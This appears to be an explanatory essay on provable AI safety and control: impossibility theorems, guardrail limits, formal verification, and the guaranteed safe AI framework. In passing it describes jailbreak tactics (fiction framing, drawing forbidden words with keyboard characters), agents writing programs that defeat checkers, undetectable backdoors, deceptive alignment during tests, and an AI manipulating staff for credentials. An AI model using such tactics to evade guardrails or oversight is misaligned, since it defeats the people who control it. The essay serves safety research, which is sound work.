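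The puzzle can be a real one, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could go through the even numbers in turn and open the safe if it found an exception. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify this program, although it is a few lines long and easy to read.

### Predicting harm

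*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which had circulated in draft since 2016, applied the same construction to AI. In its scenario, engineers have isolated a superintelligent machine and want to know whether it is safe to let out. To decide, they would need a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that determines whether a program *R* would harm people, given the state of the world *D*. Alfonseca and colleagues considered a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then calls an instruction, HarmHumans. Since Harm would have to determine whether the computation halts, no such function exists. They concluded that total containment is "in principle, impossible".

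Treating harm as a labelled instruction makes the engineers' task easier than it would be in reality, so it doesn't weaken the result. A more important assumption is that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from this that checking the machine is as hard as checking every program. But an operating system can also run any program, and engineers have still proved useful things about particular operating systems.

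They considered limiting the machine to kinds of program that people can verify. They rejected this because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They wrote that this need "seems unavoidable", which is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem. They also accepted that people use smartphones every day without proof of safety, and that in the best case a checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate.

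One example that Alfonseca and colleagues used now counts against their argument. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with a given number of internal states. To identify it, mathematicians have to work out which of the other machines never halt. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that this was still unknown for about 40 machines with five states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines, with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but that did not prevent the collaboration from solving these cases.

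### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI without giving up safety. He illustrates different kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger orders it to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. With more discretion, it might pull over on the hard shoulder, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next services. Under "delegated" control, the car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

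Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control must fail uses the order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys this order disobeys it, and a machine that disobeys it has failed to follow an order. The proof is valid, but it shows only that no machine can carry out a contradictory order. A self-driving car that ignored the order and kept driving safely would not be out of control in any sense that should worry its passenger.

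He also argues that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligent system will decide, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. Even if that is right, control doesn't always require such predictions, as the insulin pump's dose limit shows.

Yampolskiy's use of Rice's theorem is more serious. He concedes that designers can choose which program to build, and quotes Russell's remark that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that fortunately this is not the task. Yampolskiy replies that most developers won't design for safety. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. If safety researchers make up 1 per cent of the field and each is ten times as productive as the others, they have about a 9 per cent chance of building the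 first general AI. He concludes that we have a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary" AI.

Conference attendance is weak evidence of who will build which systems. The argument also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. A system whose designers ignored safety is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that this program can't be verified. But Yampolskiy's worry about developers has held up better than his calculation. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, a design their developers chose for reasons other than ease of proof.

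### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering harmful requests. When a journal published the paper in 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced that the paper proved that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

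The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt produces another blocked prompt. So for any *n*, the statement is true of some blocked prompt.

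Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one that establishes this statement for some blocked prompt, and then outputs that prompt. The program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits if *n* is a million), plus a fixed amount of other code. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would output a prompt that it had just proved no short program can output. So if the proofs are reliable, the search can never succeed, and the statement is true of some prompts but impossible to prove for any of them.

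The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev also defines these prompts as ones that the policy blocks, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets through. The claim in NIST's announcement cannot be true without some further condition, because a chatbot that refuses every prompt is useless but perfectly robust. Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. But in one of the two cases in its proof, the supposed truth that the checker fails to prove is false.

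Even without the theorem, the experimental evidence is enough to justify NIST's advice that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Vassilev cites experiments in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and describes how attackers disguise requests as fiction or draw forbidden words with keyboard characters.

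### What evidence can and can't confirm

Pérez-Acle asks which rules a gatekeeper could ever enforce with proof certificates. Checking a certificate must always finish, but finding one may take for ever. He calls a group of programs "confirmable" if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the group and never confirms one outside it. He then considers three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
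|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Responsiveness: eventually answer every request | No | No |

For safety, the gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens. The puzzle program shows why compliance is different.

Confidentiality is harder because even a leak can look like a delay. Suppose the secret is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, a program publishes "0" at once. If it is 1, the program publishes "0" only after solving a puzzle. Pérez-Acle assumes that observers see only what the program publishes, not when. If the puzzle has a solution, both reports eventually read the same, but if it has none, the report for 1 stays blank for ever, which gives the secret away. An observer who sees one blank report can never tell whether to keep waiting.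 Compliance fails for the usual reason, since a program might publish its secret after solving a puzzle.

For responsiveness, consider a program that works on a puzzle for *n* steps when it receives request number *n*. It answers the request if those steps don't solve the puzzle, and otherwise it goes silent. It answers every request exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no procedure can confirm all compliant programs. Another program answers requests only after solving a puzzle. It breaks the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no procedure can confirm all violations either.

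Pérez-Acle proves that these cases have a common explanation. Evidence can confirm that a program complies with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of its actions can prove compliance, whatever it does afterwards. Such a record can confirm "it opened the safe", but not "it will never open the safe" or "it will answer everyone". He advises rule-writers to require visible actions where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. But a program can publish the statement and still do harm. A duty to benefit people is also more like a duty to answer everyone than a simple prohibition, so it is among the rules that are hardest to certify.

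Any certifier that never approves an unsafe program misses some safe program about as long as the certifier itself. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. The certifier can't approve it, because the program would then open the safe and be unsafe. The program therefore never finds a certificate and never opens the safe, which makes it safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each needed fewer than 950 characters beyond the certifier's own code.

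### What a time limit changes

If a program may run for only *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run it for *T* steps in a sealed environment and observe its behavior. All three rules are then decidable, provided that responsiveness covers a fixed number of requests. But no method that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the gatekeeper's check on its own code and then do the opposite of the predicted behavior. If the check finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within its *T* steps, the verdict is wrong.

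Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong at every limit.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about them is decidable. This doesn't help much, because *m* bits of memory can be in 2*ᵐ* states and the worst-case check takes a comparable number of steps. For 300 bits, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

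### How often the problem arises

To find out how common such programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, with between 4 and 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe within a few steps. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

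Longer tests were less helpful for confidentiality. They no longer approved programs that leaked, but they still rejected a few that did not, up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs at some lengths. Pérez-Acle found that every error remaining at 1,024 and 4,096 steps came from a program that published the same endless sequence at different speeds depending on the secret, so one output was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

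He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about capable AI. Random instructions don't resemble the code an AI agent writes, and he says the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave. The programs that defeated his gatekeepers were only a few hundred characters long, and an agent trying to get past a known checker could write one. The Goldbach program also passed every test he gave it, up to a million steps.

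### Choosing programs that come with a proof

The main reply to all these arguments is that the theorems concern every possible program, while a designer has to prove something about only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this case in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a month after Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper. The response points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

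For each checker, Turing's proof constructs a program on which that checker fails, not a single program that defeats every checker. It is therefore a theorem that no test works for every system, but some systems can be proved safe.

A given set of axioms cannot prove some safe programs safe. For instance, a program could search for a contradiction in standard set theory and take an unsafe action only if it found one. If set theory is consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove that it is safe. A gatekeeper can still decline to run it.

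Pérez-Acle's "admission theorem" makes this reply precise. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rule, and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* that it can check, with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

*A* must include everything the gatekeeper has to admit and nothing that breaks the rule. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set *A* meets both conditions. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, *A* only has to be confirmable. When the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, *O* equals *P* and the task is impossible, but the task can be easy if the only programs it has to admit have a simple, recognisable form. The Linux operating system already checks small extensions to its core this way, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some that are harmless.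 Another way to define *A* is to require every program to come with its own proof.

The gatekeeper also rejects some good programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, and his reliable checks certified 98.2 per cent of them for safety but only 42.6 per cent for confidentiality, even excluding programs whose status he could not establish. In a separate test on simple finite machines, he admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. This crude rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better rule would admit more, but the trend suggests that simple checks may reject many large systems that are safe.

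To make AI easier to certify, Melo and colleagues suggest building it from components and operations proven to have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. They would also require the machine always to halt, as a standard neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers already does. If the network's input has *L* bits, one could in principle check all 2*ᴸ* possible inputs, though not in practice. A method that needs less computation, similar to the pump's dose limit, is to run a "judge" program on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one.

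An AI agent calls its network in a loop, which may never stop even if each call does. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They also propose a reward that falls over time, but this ensures halting only if the agent maximises that reward, which would need its own proof.

To be certifiable, a program must have a maximum input size as well as a guarantee that it halts. For example, a program could take a number, test Goldbach's conjecture for that number and open the safe if the conjecture fails. It would halt on every input, but certifying it for all inputs would still mean proving the conjecture. Melo and colleagues also stress that a machine that always halts may be badly misaligned, and that defining the judge is the hardest part in practice.

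*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) restricts what programs can do instead of how long they run. In McCann's language, a program can perform any calculation, but to send an email or issue a refund it must submit a request. A separate system checks the request against a policy, records it, and then allows it, refuses it or passes it on for outside approval. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check, because each request is a finite piece of data and the policy may use only tests that always finish. McCann has machine-checked proofs of the model's main properties, including that no action can bypass the check. The proofs don't establish that the policy is good or that an approved refund was deserved.

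CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. But today's AI agents constantly write and run new code, and much of their usefulness comes from doing so. McCann's design suggests that developers may not have to give this up, since they can prove a limit on what leaves the system without predicting everything that happens inside it. They can prove a limit on refunds or insulin doses this way. Nobody has shown that such a proof can be extended to a claim that people will be better off, but none of these impossibility theorems rules that out for a particular system.

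## Verified software and the 2023 call for provably safe systems

Engineers can prove things about the programs they write themselves, even though theorems show that no general method can do so for every possible program. By 2017 they had done this for the core of an operating system, a compiler and some of the software in a full-size helicopter. This record made it easier to believe in 2023 that proofs might also keep advanced AI under control.

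### A kernel and a compiler

The kernel is the part of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among programs. A mistake in it can undo the security of everything else on the machine. In 2009 a research group in Australia finished proving that the C code of its small kernel, seL4, can do only what a specification of the kernel's operations allows. A security theorem about the specification therefore also holds for the code. The group later proved that, in a suitably configured system, a program running on seL4 can't alter or learn another program's data without authorisation.

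The group, Trustworthy Systems, needed 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C. The proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, and a computer checked all of it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the labour at two person-years to design and write the kernel, eleven to prove it correct and nine more to improve the tools. The kernel lost little speed, taking 227 processor cycles for its standard operation for passing a message between programs, compared with 206 in a similar unverified kernel.

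The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the assembly code and boot code are correct. It also leaves out timing. One program can learn what another has been doing by timing its own memory accesses, because the other program's activity changes what is in the processor's cache. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the confidentiality proof doesn't cover these timing channels. Researchers were still working on this in July 2026, when Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) described methods of "time protection".

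The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, people have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and in the assumptions about compilers and hardware. These are the developers' own reports, but outsiders found the same pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler.

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a dose limit that an engineer has proved for an insulin pump's source code may not hold for the program that runs on the pump. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, wrote CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, and proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code does. Fisher and colleagues report that it consisted of 42,000 lines of code and proof and took three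 person-years. According to AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, the proof has since grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years of work. The proof doesn't cover source programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, such as those that divide by zero.

In 2011 John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported that a tool for generating random test programs had found 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert were all in a part that Leroy had not yet verified or in the model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler tested had them. This is good evidence that the proof achieved something, because Regehr's team was trying to break the compiler.

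Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took more work than CompCert partly because correct behaviour is harder to specify for a kernel. A compiler's specification only has to require that the output program behave like the input program, while a kernel's has to describe every operation. By that measure, a specification of what benefits people would be far harder to write than either.

### The helicopter tests

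DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software for vehicles against a "Red Team" of professional hackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The hackers had the source code and all the design documents, but no physical access to the vehicles. At the start, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They proved that the new code was free of a large class of memory errors, ignored any message without valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The last property is an instance of Pérez-Acle's responsiveness rule. The Red Team tried for six weeks to break in and failed.

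In the second phase the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer in two. One side ran the verified code, and the other ran Linux and unverified camera software. Boeing did the same on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. This time the Red Team started with full administrator access to the Linux side. They could destroy the camera software, even while the quadcopter was flying, but could not break out of the Linux side or interfere with the flight. A safety pilot on the helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled.

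The third phase added a "geofence", a verified monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft within a set area. Malicious software could not send the helicopter outside that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it arrived on a camera. As with the limit on the insulin pump, the proof covered a small component that constrained the rest of the system.

Six weeks of failed attacks can't prove that a system is secure, but they provide evidence, which a security proof can't, that the proof's assumptions were close enough to the truth. They don't show that the system is beneficial. A military helicopter that obeys only its authorised operators and never leaves its zone is controllable, but it can still do a great deal of harm inside the zone.

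Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should write code and proof together, because existing code is much harder to verify. This is a problem for verifying neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing line by line.

### Proving things about neural networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of neural networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers wanted to replace a lookup table of over two gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn.

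Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. However, there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm first lets ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when a ReLU keeps needing repair. Often, doing this for about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was enough to determine the state of all the others.

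They tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45:

- They proved six properties on every network they tried. On 42 networks, for instance, they proved two properties under which the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in specified conditions.
- Another property held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. A different one, tested on a single network, also ran out of time.
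- Two properties were false. One failed on 35 networks, which the researchers decided was acceptable. The other failure was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network.

The program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results were not guaranteed to be correct. They also covered only the advice itself. Proving that aircraft following the advice would stay apart would require a model of how both aircraft move, just as the claim about a patient's glucose requires a model of the patient. Katz and colleagues left this for future work.

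#### Faster tools

Most of the best tools now use bound propagation, which works out what range of values each part of a network can take. Suppose a tiny network turns a glucose reading *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 2, into an insulin dose

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

The dose rises with the reading until it reaches 1 and then stays there. To prove that it never exceeds 1, a simple tool would calculate that the first term is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. These ranges allow a dose of up to 2, so the tool can't prove the limit.

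The tool can then split the problem at *x* = 1. Below 1, the second term is 0 and the dose is just *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, the ranges still allow a dose of 2, because they don't account for both terms depending on the same reading. A better tool records each bound as a formula in *x*, which gives *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 and completes the proof. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, combines such formulas with splitting and uses graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

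Researchers have compared such tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that the networks and specifications grew every year up to 2022. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, whose problems included these:

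| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one pixel to the whole image slightly leaves the label unchanged |

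α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108.

These totals depend on which problems people submit, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the 2017 tests, proving that small changes to one input didn't alter the advice took six seconds when each number in the input could change by up to 0.01, but four hours when it could change by up to 0.1. The competition's vision transformers were much shallower and narrower than ordinary ones, and got only about 60 per cent of images right. Large language models have billions of parameters, and some have around a trillion.

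The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. When a tool reports that a property holds, it doesn't yet have to supply a proof that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### From robust to beneficial

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. A network is locally robust within a distance δ of an input **x** if it gives the same label to every input in which each number differs from the corresponding number in **x** by at most δ. Proving this is useful because attackers can fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see.

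Robustness compares a network's outputs with one another, not with the truth. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust. A network can also be robust around one picture while giving the same wrong label to that picture and everything close to it. Robustness also doesn't cover how those outputs affect people.

A network can't be robust to small changes around every input unless it gives every input the same label. If someone gradually changes a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label has to flip at some point, and near that point a tiny change is enough to flip it. Proofs of local robustness therefore cover only small regions around chosen inputs, and a new photograph will probably lie outside all of them. With language, even the idea of a harmless small change is doubtful, since adding "not" to a request should alter the response.

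The ACAS Xu properties are closer to what people want, because they specify the right advice for a given situation. Experts could write them because they already knew what the right advice was. Nobody can list the right answers for a general-purpose assistant in the same way.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro accepted that large language models are probably too messy to verify. They proposed using neural networks to learn how to do a task, then running a conventional program in their place. People would write the program's specification with AI's help. AI would then write the program and a proof that it met the specification, which the computer would check before running the program.

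Tegmark and Omohundro cited the seL4 operating-system kernel as evidence that verification on this scale was possible, though it took people "gargantuan effort", and they expected AI to take over the work. In 2020 an AI system could prove 56.5 per cent of a collection of formal theorems, and in 2022 another proved 82.6 per cent. These results were thin evidence for a forecast about whole operating systems, but the AI-written proofs of 2025 and 2026 have largely borne out their optimism about theorem proving.

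#### Code that carries its proof

George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. Suppose a data centre runs customers' programs and has a rule that no program may read another customer's files. A customer sends a program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The data centre checks that the proof is valid for that exact program, so it doesn't have to trust the customer. If someone later changes the program so that it breaks the rule, no valid proof can accompany it. The check need not slow the data centre down, because it can record which programs have passed.

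Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this to "provably compliant hardware", chips that run a program only if it has a suitable proof. A "provable contract" applies the same idea to physical actions, with secure hardware inside a machine checking that an action meets a formal rule before allowing it. "Meta-contracts" control how people may change the rules, for instance by requiring a specified vote.

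In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so any one of them could stop the attack. Chips could also need a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire, so whoever issues the tokens could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

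The proposal requires rules that cover every maker of powerful hardware, because an attacker could otherwise use chips that don't check proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the rules to drug approval, but the hardware itself would enforce them. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. Much of the technology didn't exist when they wrote, and no one had proved that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering.

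#### Turning a network into code

The plan depends on extracting knowledge from neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn. A network's behaviour varies smoothly with its parameters, so training can improve it in small steps, which is impossible with ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason why a conventional program could not do a trained network's job just as fast.

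In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro describe two ways to turn what a neural network has learned into a program that can be formally verified. A language model could write the program directly, much as a physicist can put an intuition for how objects fall into equations. They worry that an AI able to do this for everything it knows might already be as capable as a person, which could be too late for safety. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the first one's parameters and work out the algorithm, which would automate the research known as mechanistic interpretability. As a test, they suggest training a network to sort lists and having another AI recover the sorting method.

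The extraction doesn't have to be perfect, because the proof covers the program that people will run. An error in copying the network might make that program less useful but can't make it break the specification.

It's much less certain that useful programs of this kind exist. Sorting makes a good test because it has a short algorithm, but nobody knows of a short program that recognises faces or translates novels. The best program for such a task may be about as large and complicated as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to rapid progress in interpretability, but gave no example of a large network that anyone had replaced in this way. As a fallback for some purposes, they suggested leaving the AI as it is and requiring a proof for each action it recommends.

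### What a superintelligence can't do

The paper's main argument is that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". This is true, and it sets proof apart from most other safeguards. A guard might take a bribe and a safety test might miss something, but no AI, however intelligent, can find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 7. An AI also can't get a correct proof checker to accept a proof of a false theorem if the axioms are true.

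A theorem about a machine, though, guarantees that something is impossible only as far as its axioms describe the machine correctly, and critics of the proposal soon disputed that they would. The guarantee also covers only what the specification forbids. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. An AI that persuades an employee to reveal a password has valid credentials, so it can get in without violating that specification. The two expected AI to be able to manipulate people, so they didn't want small groups to control dangerous equipment.

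Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. It states that any sentence true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it must fail in at least one situation that fits the description of the system. They conclude that the property can be violated, and that a hostile AGI might well find a way to do so.

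A system may be safe even if nobody has a proof that it is. The description of the system may be incomplete. Suppose an engineer describes a laboratory but forgets to mention that its only door is locked. Nobody can prove from this description that intruders can't get in, because it also fits laboratories with unlocked doors, but the real laboratory is still secure. With a complete description of a computer with finite memory, every true safety property has a proof, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find.

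A more modest version of the argument is still sound. Without a proof, people can't rule out a flaw they have missed, and a capable adversary will look harder for it than they did. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very strong grounds for confidence in its safety. Their argument supports spending heavily on proofs where an attack would be catastrophic and people can state the rules precisely, but it doesn't establish that worthwhile control over AI requires them.

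### Rules in place of preferences

The three aims changed considerably in this proposal. Russell had wanted a machine that would leave its off-switch alone because it might be wrong about what people want. The control Tegmark and Omohundro propose doesn't depend on the AI's motives, because a chip without tokens stops running, whatever the AI is trying to do. Transparency came to mean extracting code that a theorem prover can work with. People might be able to read parts of that code, but the guarantee doesn't require them to.

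In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, benefit became compliance with stated rules, which is closer to Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* than to Russell's assistance games. A chip that runs nothing obeys every prohibition, so the benefit has to come from the task and from whoever chooses the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level contracts might encode "basic human values", but they list as an open problem which principles, from Asimov's laws onwards, could be made precise enough. They recommend starting with fields such as computer security, where people can already write down much of what they want.

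## Guaranteed safe AI, 2024: world model, specification and verifier

Others besides Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs about AI in 2023. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, several researchers realised that their separate plans were converging, as Ben Goldhaber recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In May 2024 they published what the plans had in common as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Goldhaber, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

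Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean any approach that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes that an AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally by producing a proof certificate. They want the result to be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The verifier can check the AI's outputs against a world model that people have written and read. This model doesn't have to be the AI's own, so the check is possible even if the AI has no world model or has one that nobody can extract.

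### The Open Agency Architecture

Much of the framework comes from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan that David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, posted in December 2022. The plan's aim was an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which AI might cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. The plan's name comes from the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of an "open agency", in which many people and AI services work together like an organisation, instead of a single AI acting as an agent.

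Dalrymple's plan separates three jobs that a large neural network usually does at once. Some AI services help people build a world model and write down what they want. Others search for a plan that does well in that model, and a third group carries out the plan in real time. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games. Dalrymple thought building it would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

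The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- **Scientific sufficiency.** People can build a model that is accurate enough about everything that matters for the task, and that they collectively understand as well as they understand existing science.
- **Deontic sufficiency.** There is a list of features of the future, all of them understandable to people, such that keeping every feature within its limit makes an existential catastrophe unlikely.
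- **Model-checking feasibility.** A verified program can prove how well a trained AI does on those features in the model. Other AI systems can speed up the program's search but can't affect whether its answer is correct.
- **Time-bounded optimisation.** Developers can train AI systems that pursue a goal for a limited time and then stop.

Kolly and Segerie illustrate the second hypothesis with music. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The example makes the idea plausible, but it's an unusually easy case because the danger depends almost entirely on one number, which physicists already know how to measure.

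davidad expected that if any hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the third hypothesis, because if nobody finds a proof, nobody deploys the system. It's less convincing for the first two. If the world model or the list of features leaves out something important, the verifier will still find valid proofs, and the omission may only come to light afterwards.

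davidad was asked whether this was basically Russell's provably beneficial AI, and replied that the two had a lot in common. He had once criticised Russell on the ground that no formal model can prove anything about effects in the real world, but had come to think that people could plausibly make good enough models. Two differences remained. Russell's machine learns preferences mainly from behaviour, while davidad wanted people to state theirs in conversation, in a form that others could read. He also thought that getting through the dangerous period would not require an AI to learn very much about human values.

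### Why testing and interpretability were not enough

Dalrymple developed the plan into a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, compares two kinds of evidence. In an ordinary evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely. If that happens rarely enough, the developer releases it. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

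for every starting condition *C* in the set *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome given *C* is at most *p*.

*I* can be infinite, so nobody could test every condition in it. Users can also embed a model in larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone can sample.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that some failures are hard to find however long testers look. One is a backdoor, a trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will reveal. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during tests because it has inferred that it is being tested. A powerful system may also change the world so much that its tests no longer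 resemble the situations it faces.

They prefer to compare their approach with civil engineering. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Nora Ammann, another co-author, says that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now calculate that a particular bridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing in ten years if the load stays below a stated limit. They use a model of the bridge, so their calculations cover loads that nobody has driven across it. The comparison makes the framework look a little better than it is, because engineers could also learn from many collapsed bridges.

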